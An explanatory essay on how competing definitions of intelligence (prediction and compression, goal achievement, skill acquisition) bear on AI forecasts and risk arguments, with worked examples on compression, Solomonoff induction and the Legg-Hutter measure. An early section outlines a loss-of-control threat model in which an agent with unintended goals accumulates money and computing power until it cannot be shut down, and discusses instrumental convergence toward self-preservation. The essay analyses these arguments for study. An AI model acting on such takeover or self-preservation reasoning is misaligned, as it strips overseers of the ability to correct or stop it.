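# How the choice of intelligence definition shapes AI threat models and forecasts

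## Three definitions of intelligence and why arguments about AI risk depend on them

*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) finds little consensus in neuroscience, cognitive science or education about what intelligence is, and adds that research on artificial intelligence (AI) has largely inherited the ambiguity. Arguments about AI risk mostly rely on three definitions. The prediction definition says intelligence is the ability to predict data well, which is equivalent to compressing it into few bits. The goal definition says it is the ability to achieve goals across many environments. The skill-acquisition definition says it is how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks.

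The choice of definition matters because many arguments about AI risk include the claim that a more intelligent system will behave in a certain way. Depending on the definition, that claim can be nearly a truism or a bold claim about machines that needs evidence. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that people who think human-level AI has arrived and people who think it is decades away often cite overlapping evidence.

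### How AI systems learn, and how people test them

The systems in dispute are mostly language models. These run on neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these strengths (the "weights") in stages.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text or other data in a very large collection. The model reads part of a passage and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base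 model" that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task.

Developers then refine the base model, largely through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. Sometimes the reward comes from people, who mark which of several answers they prefer. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check that the answer is right. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely in later attempts. Frontier models use both stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a September 2026 model, credits "big bets" across pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (the effort to make a model act as people intend).

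Two of the definitions correspond to ways of training AI models. Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts, and reinforcement learning scores it on how well it reaches a goal that someone has set. Neither score directly measures how quickly the model learns something new.

An agent is a system that chooses actions over time to bring about some outcome. A model that answers one question and stops is hardly an agent. Developers turn it into one by adding a harness (or "scaffolding"), software that gives the model a task, stores its memory and passes its actions to other programs, such as a web browser. Researchers compare models and agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The *International AI Safety Report* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real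 world.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a threshold of broad human-level ability, which different authors measure in different ways. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "superintelligence" for systems that surpass the human level.

A threat model describes, step by step, how AI could cause serious harm and what would have to be true for that to happen. For example, a threat model about losing control of AI might start with a company building an agent that plans better than its staff but has different goals from the ones the company meant to give it. The agent gathers money and computing power, and by the time anyone notices, nobody can shut it down. Each step is a separate claim, and the argument fails if a critic refutes any one of them. Several of the steps depend on assumptions about what a very intelligent system would be like.

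### A case on which the definitions differ

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) illustrates prediction with a student who has just moved house. The student allows 30 minutes to walk to school, notices after 20 minutes that half the distance remains, and starts running.

Suppose three students live on that street. Ana has lived there for ten years and can tell you to the minute how long any walk will take in any weather, but she is often late because she seldom gets up in time. Ben estimates poorly, but he gets to class on time by leaving early, running, or persuading a neighbour to drive him, as he did in the three towns where he lived before. Chloe moved in on Monday and was late that day, but by Friday she could judge distances as well as Ana could after a year.

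Ana ranks first under the prediction definition, Ben under the goal definition and Chloe under the skill-acquisition definition. All three rankings fit the same facts, and studying the walk to school more closely would not help us choose between them.

In everyday speech, people seldom have to choose between definitions of intelligence, because the relevant abilities tend to go together in humans, though they need not in machines. The computer scientist John McCarthy points out in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that a child's ability to repeat a long string of digits correlates well with the child's other intellectual abilities, while the task is trivial for even a very limited computer. A test that is good evidence of a child's general ability can therefore be no evidence of a program's.

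### From test scores to goals

The modern measurement of intelligence began with the correlation among people's abilities. *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, a 1923 paper by the psychologist Edwin Boring, described what the new mental tests had established. When a large group took a test, their scores differed widely. The scores barely changed when the group repeated the test, and the differences between individuals stayed roughly the same when they took a different one. From these findings Boring drew his famous definition, "Intelligence is what the tests test."

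Boring meant the formula seriously, as a starting point. Boring called the definition narrow, wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word than "intelligence", and expected further observation to extend the meaning. The article also compares intelligence to power in physics (the amount of work done in a given time) and special abilities to the machines that use the power. Boring wrote that it would be folly to bet one's fortune on the power and forget the machine. People who describe AI systems as having "more" or "less" intelligence still treat it as a quantity, like power.

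A definition tied to tests for humans was of little use to people building programs, so AI researchers defined intelligence in terms of goals. McCarthy called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" and said it occurs in varying kinds and degrees in people, many animals and some machines. He argued that intelligence involves many mechanisms rather than a single thing, and that researchers understand only some of them, so the question of whether a given machine is intelligent has no yes-or-no answer.

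*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the largest collection of competing definitions. It contains about 70: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter, both AI researchers, thought the definitions had strong similarities. They picked out three recurring features (an individual interacting with an environment, success at some objective, and adaptation to different objectives and environments) and combined them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They argued that this definition implicitly includes learning and understanding, since both help an agent succeed.

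The list only partly supports that synthesis. Half of the AI researchers' definitions contain the word "goal". None of the 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert groups does, but 14 of them mention learning or acquiring something. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow's entry, "the capacity to acquire capacity", is an early version of the skill-acquisition definition. No entry mentions prediction or compression, though one comes close by describing the perception of order in what had seemed disordered. The goal definition is therefore the best candidate for what AI researchers meant by "intelligence" in 2007, but a weaker candidate for what everyone meant.

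Legg and Hutter doubted that any definition of intelligence could be objectively correct, though some are more concise, precise and general than others. Chen takes a similar view from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one is a proposal, to be judged by its closeness to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness for science and simplicity. Carnap applied these tests to a dispute over the word "probability" and concluded that some people meant how strongly evidence supports a claim, while others meant how often something happens in the long run. No wider concept covered both. Chen is more hopeful about finding a single concept of intelligence, and proposes one that combines the ability to predict with the ability to benefit from the predictions.

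### Definition, measure and threshold

Much confusion comes from conflating definitions, measures and thresholds, which are easy to tell apart in the case of a fever. Physics defines temperature in terms of the motion of molecules, a thermometer measures it, and a doctor who calls 38°C a fever is applying a threshold. Someone can accept the definition but distrust the thermometer, or trust the thermometer but think the threshold should be higher than 38°C.

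A definition of intelligence states what the word means, a measure turns intelligence into a score, and a threshold sets how much counts as AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, uses the skill-acquisition definition, for example. It measures intelligence with ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, by comparing the number of actions an AI needs with the number that ordinary people needed. It would call a system AGI if the system could learn "any skill a human can" and needed no more experience than a person to do so.

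ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 99.9% on the measure with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests, and 62.7% with a plainer one. In a run with the fuller harness, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still did not call the model AGI, although *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president had welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". ARC Prize's position is consistent, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and "any skill a human can" covers much more.

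The link between a definition and its measure is often weak. Social scientists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) says a sound test requires narrowing a broad concept to an explicit definition, building an instrument that fits the definition, and only then taking measurements. Benchmark designers often skip the first step. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they were measuring or none at all. It is therefore unclear how far a high score on such a benchmark reflects intelligence.

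Thresholds vary just as much. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which bases the threshold on the labour market and leaves out learning speed. Aguilera Briones tested the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against several families of definition, using sources from 2024 and 2025. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on skill acquisition did not, and the economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One author did all the scoring, so the details are open to challenge, but the families measure different things, and a new benchmark result would not change that.

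### Where the word enters four arguments about AI risk

The scaling argument is that training larger models on more data with more computing power makes them more intelligent, and will eventually make them more intelligent than humans. In this argument, "intelligence" means whatever increases with scale. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Taken literally, this claim means that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence.

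Brock (2026) objects in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. Things can be ranked without the steps between them being equal. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by which scratches which, but corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. The objection weakens forecasts that extend a straight line to predict a date. It has less force against the forecast that AI will overtake people, which requires only a ranking. Someone who holds the prediction definition can also answer that bits do add up, but must then explain why saving bits should make a system more capable of harm. The goal definition does not require a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defends a version of it on which general intelligence resists reduction to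 one linear quantity.

According to the agency argument, sufficiently intelligent systems will pursue their own goals, even if their makers wanted only a tool that answers questions. How much the argument has to assume depends on how intelligence is defined. A system could predict text perfectly without having any goals. The argument has to assume less under the goal definition, which describes intelligence in terms of pursuing goals. Even then, a system might be able to achieve goals that someone else sets without having any of its own.

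Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe combine it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. These arguments usually define intelligence narrowly. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes a very intelligent system as one that is very good at means-ends reasoning, a skill that does not determine which ends the system pursues. A richer concept of intelligence would constrain those ends. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* points to a Kantian tradition in which greater rationality brings a better grasp of what is moral. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also rejects the separation of intelligence from goals, but argues that evolved intelligence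 always comes with values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This claim is about organisms and needs separate support before it can be applied to trained systems.

According to the takeoff argument, AI could go from human level to far beyond it quickly, because AI that can do the work of AI researchers will build better AI, which will build better AI still. The statistician I. J. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would surpass them at designing machines. McCarthy also thought that an AI system might one day bootstrap itself by thinking about AI. The argument works only if the ability that improves is the ability to do AI research. If each new model predicted text a little better but was no better at research,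 the process would stall after one round.

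## Intelligence as prediction and compression

Ana's skill at predicting walking times put her first under the prediction definition, but it looks narrow because the subject is narrow. Defenders of the definition have a much broader subject in mind. A system that predicts the next word of anything people write has to learn spelling, grammar, facts and the reasoning that connects those facts. The word after "the capital of Peru is" depends on geography, and the number after an equals sign in a physics textbook depends on the calculation before it. On this view, a system that predicted all such text as well as possible would have most of what people mean by understanding.

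The definition also measures intelligence in an exact unit, the bit. People can count the bits a program needs to encode a physics textbook even if they disagree about whether it understands physics.

### Why prediction and compression are the same task

Lossless compression rewrites data in fewer bits (binary digits, 0 or 1) from which a receiver can recover the original exactly. It does this by giving common things short codes. Morse code, for instance, uses a single dot for E and longer codes for rare letters. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out the limit in 1948. A symbol to which a predictor gives probability p should take −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, 3 bits for 1/8, and 0 bits for a certainty. Doubling the probability of the symbol that actually comes next therefore saves exactly one bit, as Tommy He (2026) notes in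 *tufazip*.

Suppose a town has four days of sun and then four days of rain. One predictor gives even odds every day. The other gives even odds on the first day, and then a 7/8 probability each day that the weather will be the same as the day before.

| Days | Weather | Even-odds predictor | Cost | Persistence predictor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sun | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 2–4 | sun | 1/2 each day | 3 bits | 7/8 each day | 0.58 bits |
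| 5 | rain | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| 6–8 | rain | 1/2 each day | 3 bits | 7/8 each day | 0.58 bits |
| Total | | | 8 bits | | 5.16 bits |

The persistence predictor needs many bits on the day the weather changes, but its log loss, the average number of bits per symbol, is still only 0.64, compared with 1 for the even-odds predictor. If sun and rain had alternated daily, it would have needed 22 bits in total, nearly three times as many as the even-odds predictor.

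A day's weather can add a fraction of a bit, such as 0.19, to the length of a message because a method called arithmetic coding encodes all the days together. The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the predictor's probabilities, with one part for sun and one for rain. It keeps the part that matches what happened, divides that part for the next day, and so on. Better predictions leave a wider final interval, and it takes fewer binary digits to specify a number inside a wider interval. The persistence predictor ends with an interval about 0.028 wide, and −log₂ 0.028 is the 5.16 bits in the table. Rounding adds fewer than two bits to the entire message, however long it is. A receiver who runs the same predictor can repeat the divisions to recover the weather.

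*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) shows that any compressor can also be used to make predictions. The method adds each possible next symbol to the data, measures how much longer the compressed file becomes, and gives higher probability to the symbols that lengthen it less. The paper applies this method to gzip, a common file compression program, to fill in the missing halves of photographs, though the results are very noisy.

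Pretraining fits this scheme exactly because it minimises the average of −log₂ p over the training text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that developers who pretrain a language model are therefore directly optimising it to encode text in as few bits as possible.

### The best possible predictor

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a chosen reference machine. It is the limit on how far the object can be compressed. A million digits of pi look patternless, but a program of a few lines prints them, so their complexity is small. A million digits from a fair ten-sided die almost certainly have no program much shorter than the digits themselves. The choice of machine changes an object's complexity by at most a fixed amount, because a program written for one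 machine will run on another with a translator added.

Ray Solomonoff turned the same idea into a method of prediction in 1964. Solomonoff induction takes every program that could serve as a predictor and gives each a starting weight of 2^(-n), where n is the program's length in bits. It averages the programs' predictions by weight, and after each new symbol it multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program had given the symbol. Shorter programs start with more weight, but a longer program can overtake them by predicting better. For example, if a 10-bit program and a 13-bit program have predicted equally well so far, the shorter one has eight times the weight. If the shorter program then gives the next symbol a probability of 1/32 and the longer one gives it 1/2, the longer program ends up with twice the weight of the shorter one.

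The strongest theoretical argument for the prediction definition is a guarantee about this mixture. If S(x) is the probability that the mixture gives to some data x, and q(x) is the probability that any single program q in the mixture gives to it, then S(x) is at least 2^(−length of q) × q(x), because S(x) is a sum that includes q's weighted term. Taking −log₂ of both sides shows that the mixture needs at most as many bits to encode x as q does, plus the length of q. Solomonoff induction therefore eventually learns any computable regularity. For example, if a 1,000-bit program predicts a library perfectly, Solomonoff induction needs at most 1,000 bits to encode the whole library, even if the library is endless.

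Nobody can build the ideal predictor, so real predictors can only approximate it. One obstacle is that Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed. If a program could compute it for any string, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, and by definition no program that short can print such a string. Solomonoff induction runs into a related obstacle. It has to consider every program, including those that run forever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify them.

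### From a prize for small files to language models

Marcus Hutter, who with Legg defined intelligence in terms of achieving goals, has also funded a prize for better compression since 2006. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* gives the reasoning: "While intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers." Entrants compress the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia, a file called enwik9. The score includes the size of the decompressor, because otherwise an entrant could store the text inside it. The September 2024 record of 110,793,128 bytes is about a ninth of the original size and only 5% below the 2019 baseline. By then the prize had paid out €29,945.

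Language models soon made it possible to test the idea at a much larger scale. *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77* (Fu, 2023) announced a talk by Jack Rae of OpenAI titled "Compression for AGI". Rae argued that large models were beginning to confirm a hypothesis more than 70 years old, that statistical models which compress their data better learn more from it. If so, a lower log loss suggests that a model has learned more that it can use on other tasks, because the most compact way to encode a huge and varied body of text is to learn the things that produced it.

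Delétang and colleagues tested whether a language model's predictive ability extends beyond text. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on websites, books and code, to compress photographs and recorded speech in pieces of 2,048 bytes. According to their table of results, it reduced the images to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0% (their abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%). PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3%. Small models trained only on Wikipedia failed at this task. One of them shrank Wikipedia to 17% of its original size but more than doubled the size of the images. Delétang and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's success to its ability to adapt to the data in front of it without any change to its weights. The results are good evidence that broad training in prediction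 produces something more general than a knowledge of English.

However, the comparison leaves out Chinchilla's own size. If the weights are counted, as they would be under Hutter's rules, the "compressed" images are about 140 times as large as the originals. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that counting the model's size has made the contest irrelevant to modern AI. It gives the example of a model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text. The larger model would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its extra size.

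Prequential coding avoids having to send the model's weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes a piece of the data, both sides train on it in exactly the same way, and the sender uses the improved model for the next piece. The total code length is the sum of the losses during training plus the length of a short program, so a model that learns fast has a short code, whatever its size. In October 2026, Tommy He reported that a 163-million-parameter network, which started from a small pretrained one and kept learning as it read, had compressed enwik9 to 105,388,353 bytes, including the decoder. That is nearly 5% below the Hutter Prize record, but *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that it takes two high-end Nvidia chips about a week. The prize allows about 50 hours and 10 gigabytes of memory.

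Greene tested whether the models had simply memorised the text by using news articles that appeared about a year after the release of Qwen3, a family of openly available models. Excluding the weights, the smallest of the three models tested compressed the articles to 0.80 bits per byte and the largest to 0.60, compared with 2.47 for zstd, a standard compressor. The models had never seen these articles, so the compression came from regularities that carry over to new text.

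### Scoring whole agents in bits

Most AI products now combine a model with tools, and log loss alone does not measure what the tools add. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) extends the measure to the whole system. It counts how many extra bits the system needs, on average, to reproduce the right output for a given task, and defines a tool's value as the number of bits it saves.

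In the chess experiment, a language model needed 9.83 bits to encode each move of a recorded game, but only 6.55 with software that listed the legal moves. Relevant documents reduced the number of bits needed to answer a factual question from 24.46 to 6.17. Irrelevant documents saved only 2.95 bits on average and increased the number needed on 24 of 100 questions. In the fifth setting, short stories, the number of bits fell from 292 to 127.5 when the system tried 64 summaries instead of one, with most of the reduction coming in the first few attempts.

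Qin and Zhang make a good case that measuring in bits reveals progress that success rates miss. A system that succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and one that succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰ differ by 90 bits, but both look like failures in any test of ordinary size. The experiments are small, though, and the accounting is less strict than Hutter's. It leaves out tools and documents that both sides share, so a system with the answers in its database would get a nearly perfect score. The method can measure what a component adds to a given system on a given task, but it does not yet provide a scale for ranking agents in general.

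### What holders of the definition conclude about risk

People who think of intelligence as prediction see progress as continuous, because log loss falls in small steps that anyone with the model can measure. They therefore expect no sudden change from tool to mind. A predictor also doesn't need goals of its own. An excellent predictor of text will convincingly complete either a fraudulent email or a bank's warning about such emails, depending on the opening it is given, so the aim comes from the user. This view naturally suggests that misuse will come before loss of control, and that the first question to ask about a model is who can use it.

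The inference about smoothness is weaker than it looks, because a smooth measure is compatible with a sudden change in what people can do with a model. The system that succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about one time in a thousand, has made 90 bits of progress with no visible effect. Nine more bits bring it to one success in two. If the task is dangerous, those nine bits turn a harmless system into a dangerous one. The measure would warn only people who had already measured the right task in bits.

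If intelligence is defined as prediction and compression, a system can be intelligent without wanting anything, because the mathematics includes no goal. Products built on such systems may still have goals, because developers train base models further with reinforcement learning and put them in harnesses. Whether predictors acquire goals in the process is an empirical question that the definition cannot settle.

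Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, presents an ambitious recent version of this view in *What is Intelligence?* (2025). He recalls that nobody expected an excellent next-word predictor to be "a real AI", but holds that Google's language model LaMDA seemingly turned out to be one in 2021. MIT's Poggio Lab summarizes the book's thesis as the claim that intelligence is prediction, whatever it runs on, in an unbroken line from the first self-replicating molecules to modern AI. On this account, language models have intelligence rather than imitating it.

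Agüera y Arcas believes that machines are already intelligent, but he does not conclude that they will take over. Long Now's *On Interdependence* (2026), the notice for a talk, gives the argument that life on Earth does not tend to thrive through dominance hierarchies and that cooperation is as vital as competition. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive as societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model. If so, the task is more to organise and govern a network of people and machines than to contain a single superior mind.

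This optimistic conclusion rests more on biology than on the definition of intelligence as prediction, so someone could accept the definition and reject the conclusion. The biological record also gives reason for concern. When single cells joined to form bodies, they cooperated successfully, but most lost the ability to live or reproduce on their own, and humans could end up in a similar position.

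### Three objections

Critics say that the prediction definition rewards a system for predicting whatever takes up the most space, even when something else matters more. In a photograph of a lawn with a snake in it, nearly all the bits describe blades of grass, but a person about to walk across the lawn cares about the snake. In *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) asks whether the winning programs learn the meaning of Wikipedia, its syntax, or only its formatting.

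Part of the objection has a clear answer. If the blades of grass are truly unpredictable, no predictor can reduce its average error on them below a fixed minimum, so the grass cannot give one good predictor an advantage over another. Formatting is predictable, but once a model has learned its regularities, further gains must come from predicting other things. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also supports the defence, reporting that models that compress text better tend to score higher on other tests.

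Another reply is to accept an inexact copy. Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* treats the training of language models as lossy compression, like shrinking a photo from 25 megabytes to 3 with no difference that a casual viewer would notice. For Qin and Zhang's stories, an exact encoding took 445.5 bits per story, while a version that a judging model accepted as equivalent in meaning took 127.5. But someone has to decide what counts as equivalent, and the number of bits rose steadily as the judge became stricter. The word "not" in a contract may take only a few bits to encode and still reverse the contract's meaning. A safety researcher cannot tell from a total in bits whether a model has learned the few things that would make it dangerous.

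A second, related complaint is that the definition does not specify which data matter. The persistence predictor was better in one town and much worse in another, where the weather alternated. The Hutter Prize rules even let entrants tune a program to enwik9 alone, so a program could hold the record and fail on every other file.

Hutter dealt with the choice of data by picking a file that covers as much human knowledge as possible. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* proposes scoring predictions of future edits to Wikipedia, which is a better safeguard because nobody can memorise text that does not exist yet. Solomonoff induction avoids the choice by covering all computable data, but it is impossible to run. Qin and Zhang accept that the measure depends on the data and call this "a feature, not a nuisance". In practice this seems right, but it weakens the claim that intelligence is a single quantity.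 The definition gives a family of measures, one for each body of data, and a threat model has to specify which one it relies on. For example, a model's log loss on protein sequences is more relevant to biological weapons than its log loss on football reports.

*AGI as Second Being* (Wang and Ji, 2025) objects that prediction and compression always rely on existing structures, such as rules of grammar, cause and effect, and the distinction between objects and their properties. Defining intelligence as prediction and compression does not explain where these structures come from. The paper argues that Newton and Einstein produced new structures rather than only compressing the old data further.

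A defender can reply that this describes compression too narrowly. A new concept is part of a program, and Solomonoff induction considers all programs, including those with concepts that nobody has thought of. Einstein's theory would gain weight over Newton's because it encodes the orbit of Mercury in fewer bits. Real networks also find some structure without anyone supplying it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) studies why networks learn simple, structured patterns faster than arbitrary ones, and links the effect to compression.

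The reply succeeds as a defence of the definition, which only has to say what makes one set of concepts better than another. It does not explain how a system with limited time finds the better set. Case and Danger ran into this problem in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, when they built AlexNot, a program without neural networks that solves visual puzzles by searching for the shortest rules that fit the examples. It solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing on each. To make the search manageable, they had to build in pattern-matchers for basic knowledge, and one section of their paper is titled "Compression Is Not All You Need".

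## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

Under the goal definition, a system is intelligent to the extent that it can bring about what it aims for. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, criticise tests in which a system's answers have no effect on what happens next, because success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". Prediction, memory, planning and learning count only as far as they help the system succeed.

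The definition doesn't depend on how a system works inside, so it can cover people, dogs, chess programs and companies. Critics object that an enormous table of stored answers could then count as intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept that it would, if it really did well across a huge range of situations. There is a good practical argument for their view when the subject is risk. An AI agent that empties someone's bank account does the same harm whether it reasoned its way in or looked up the steps.

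### The universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. An environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the exchange repeats. The reward is a number that indicates how well things are going, and the agent's task is to collect as much of it as possible. Animal trainers use treats in the same way, to teach a dog a goal that they can't explain to it.

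In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins each round and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins about half the rounds. If both coins have heads on both sides, always guessing one never wins, but an agent that tracks the results soon switches to guessing two. To do well in both games, an agent has to learn, although learning is not explicitly part of the definition.

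The formula adds up an agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with one term for every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
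- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test. An agent that favours simple explanations will tend to do well in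 the environments with the most weight.

Because the measure covers so many environments, luck in any one of them has little effect on the result. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. The player gets the note for saying yes, but does not know that saying yes in the thirteenth round means being shot. Yes is still the intelligent answer in that round, even though someone not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and live.

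The measure also ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, scores very low because it can only play chess. A program that only records which actions have brought rewards after each observation scores higher, and a version with a longer memory that also plans two steps ahead generally scores higher still.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes Υ as only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter suggest generating random programs that describe environments, running the agent in each one, and weighting the results by program length.

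### Two environments and two rankings

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze with complexity 1 and a market with complexity 3. The maze then has a weight of 2⁻¹, or 1/2, and the market 2⁻³, or 1/8. Agent A collects 0.9 of the possible reward in the maze and 0.1 in the market, so its score is 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.4625. Agent B collects 0.5 in the maze and 0.9 in the market. The last column of the table gives the scores if the complexities are swapped.

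| | Reward in the maze | Reward in the market | Score if the maze is simpler | Score if the market is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4625 | 0.1625 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3625 | 0.5125 |

A is the more intelligent agent in one column and B in the other because the columns use different reference machines, the computers on which the shortest programs run. The maze has a short description on a machine with a built-in instruction for mazes, as does the market on a machine with a built-in instruction for prices. Changing the machine alters complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters little when measuring the length of a long file. But here complexity is an exponent, so a difference of two bits changes a weight fourfold. A leads only if the maze is simpler than the market by more than one bit.

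*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine, and concludes that scores on the measure are "entirely subjective". Leike and Hutter take any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, and imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to that policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Some reference machine can describe this environment with a very short program, so the environment gets most of the weight in the score. On that machine, doing nothing scores almost as high as any agent could. Hutter's AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the top score when it and the measure use the same machine, can score close to the minimum when they use different ones.

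Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor, does not have this weakness. It sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, and can correct a bad starting assumption, so changing the reference machine adds only a limited number of errors. But an agent that starts out convinced that opening a door leads to disaster never opens it, so it never finds out that it was wrong.

Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that rankings could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. The toy case gives them some support, since a third agent that collected 0.95 in both environments would come first on either machine. However, no agent can beat another in every computable environment, because for any agent, someone can construct an environment that rewards its actions and punishes its rival's.

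Another reply is to look for a natural machine that nobody could call rigged. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's attempt to rank machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, which found that the calculation has no stable answer. One could instead require short translation programs between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard. Short translators are also a weak safeguard, because Leike and Hutter's rigged machine needs only ten extra bits to run programs written for the original, yet it can keep an agent following a policy until the expected reward falls to a thousandth of the maximum.

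A third possibility is a "symmetric" weighting, which Leike and Hutter credit to Legg and Veness. It gives an agent that acts at random a score of exactly 1/2. One way to do this is to pair every environment with an equally weighted copy in which the rewards are reversed. An agent that ignores its perceptions then gains in one environment what it loses in the other, so doing nothing can no longer score above 1/2. But this weighting still doesn't settle whether A or B is more intelligent.

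The best reply is probably to give up on a neutral weighting and choose the environments deliberately. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes partway, welcoming the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejecting the appeal to Occam's razor. Another reason to drop the original weights, which *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, is that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. An office with colleagues, a budget and an internet connection is surely above 100 bits, so it would barely affect the score. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

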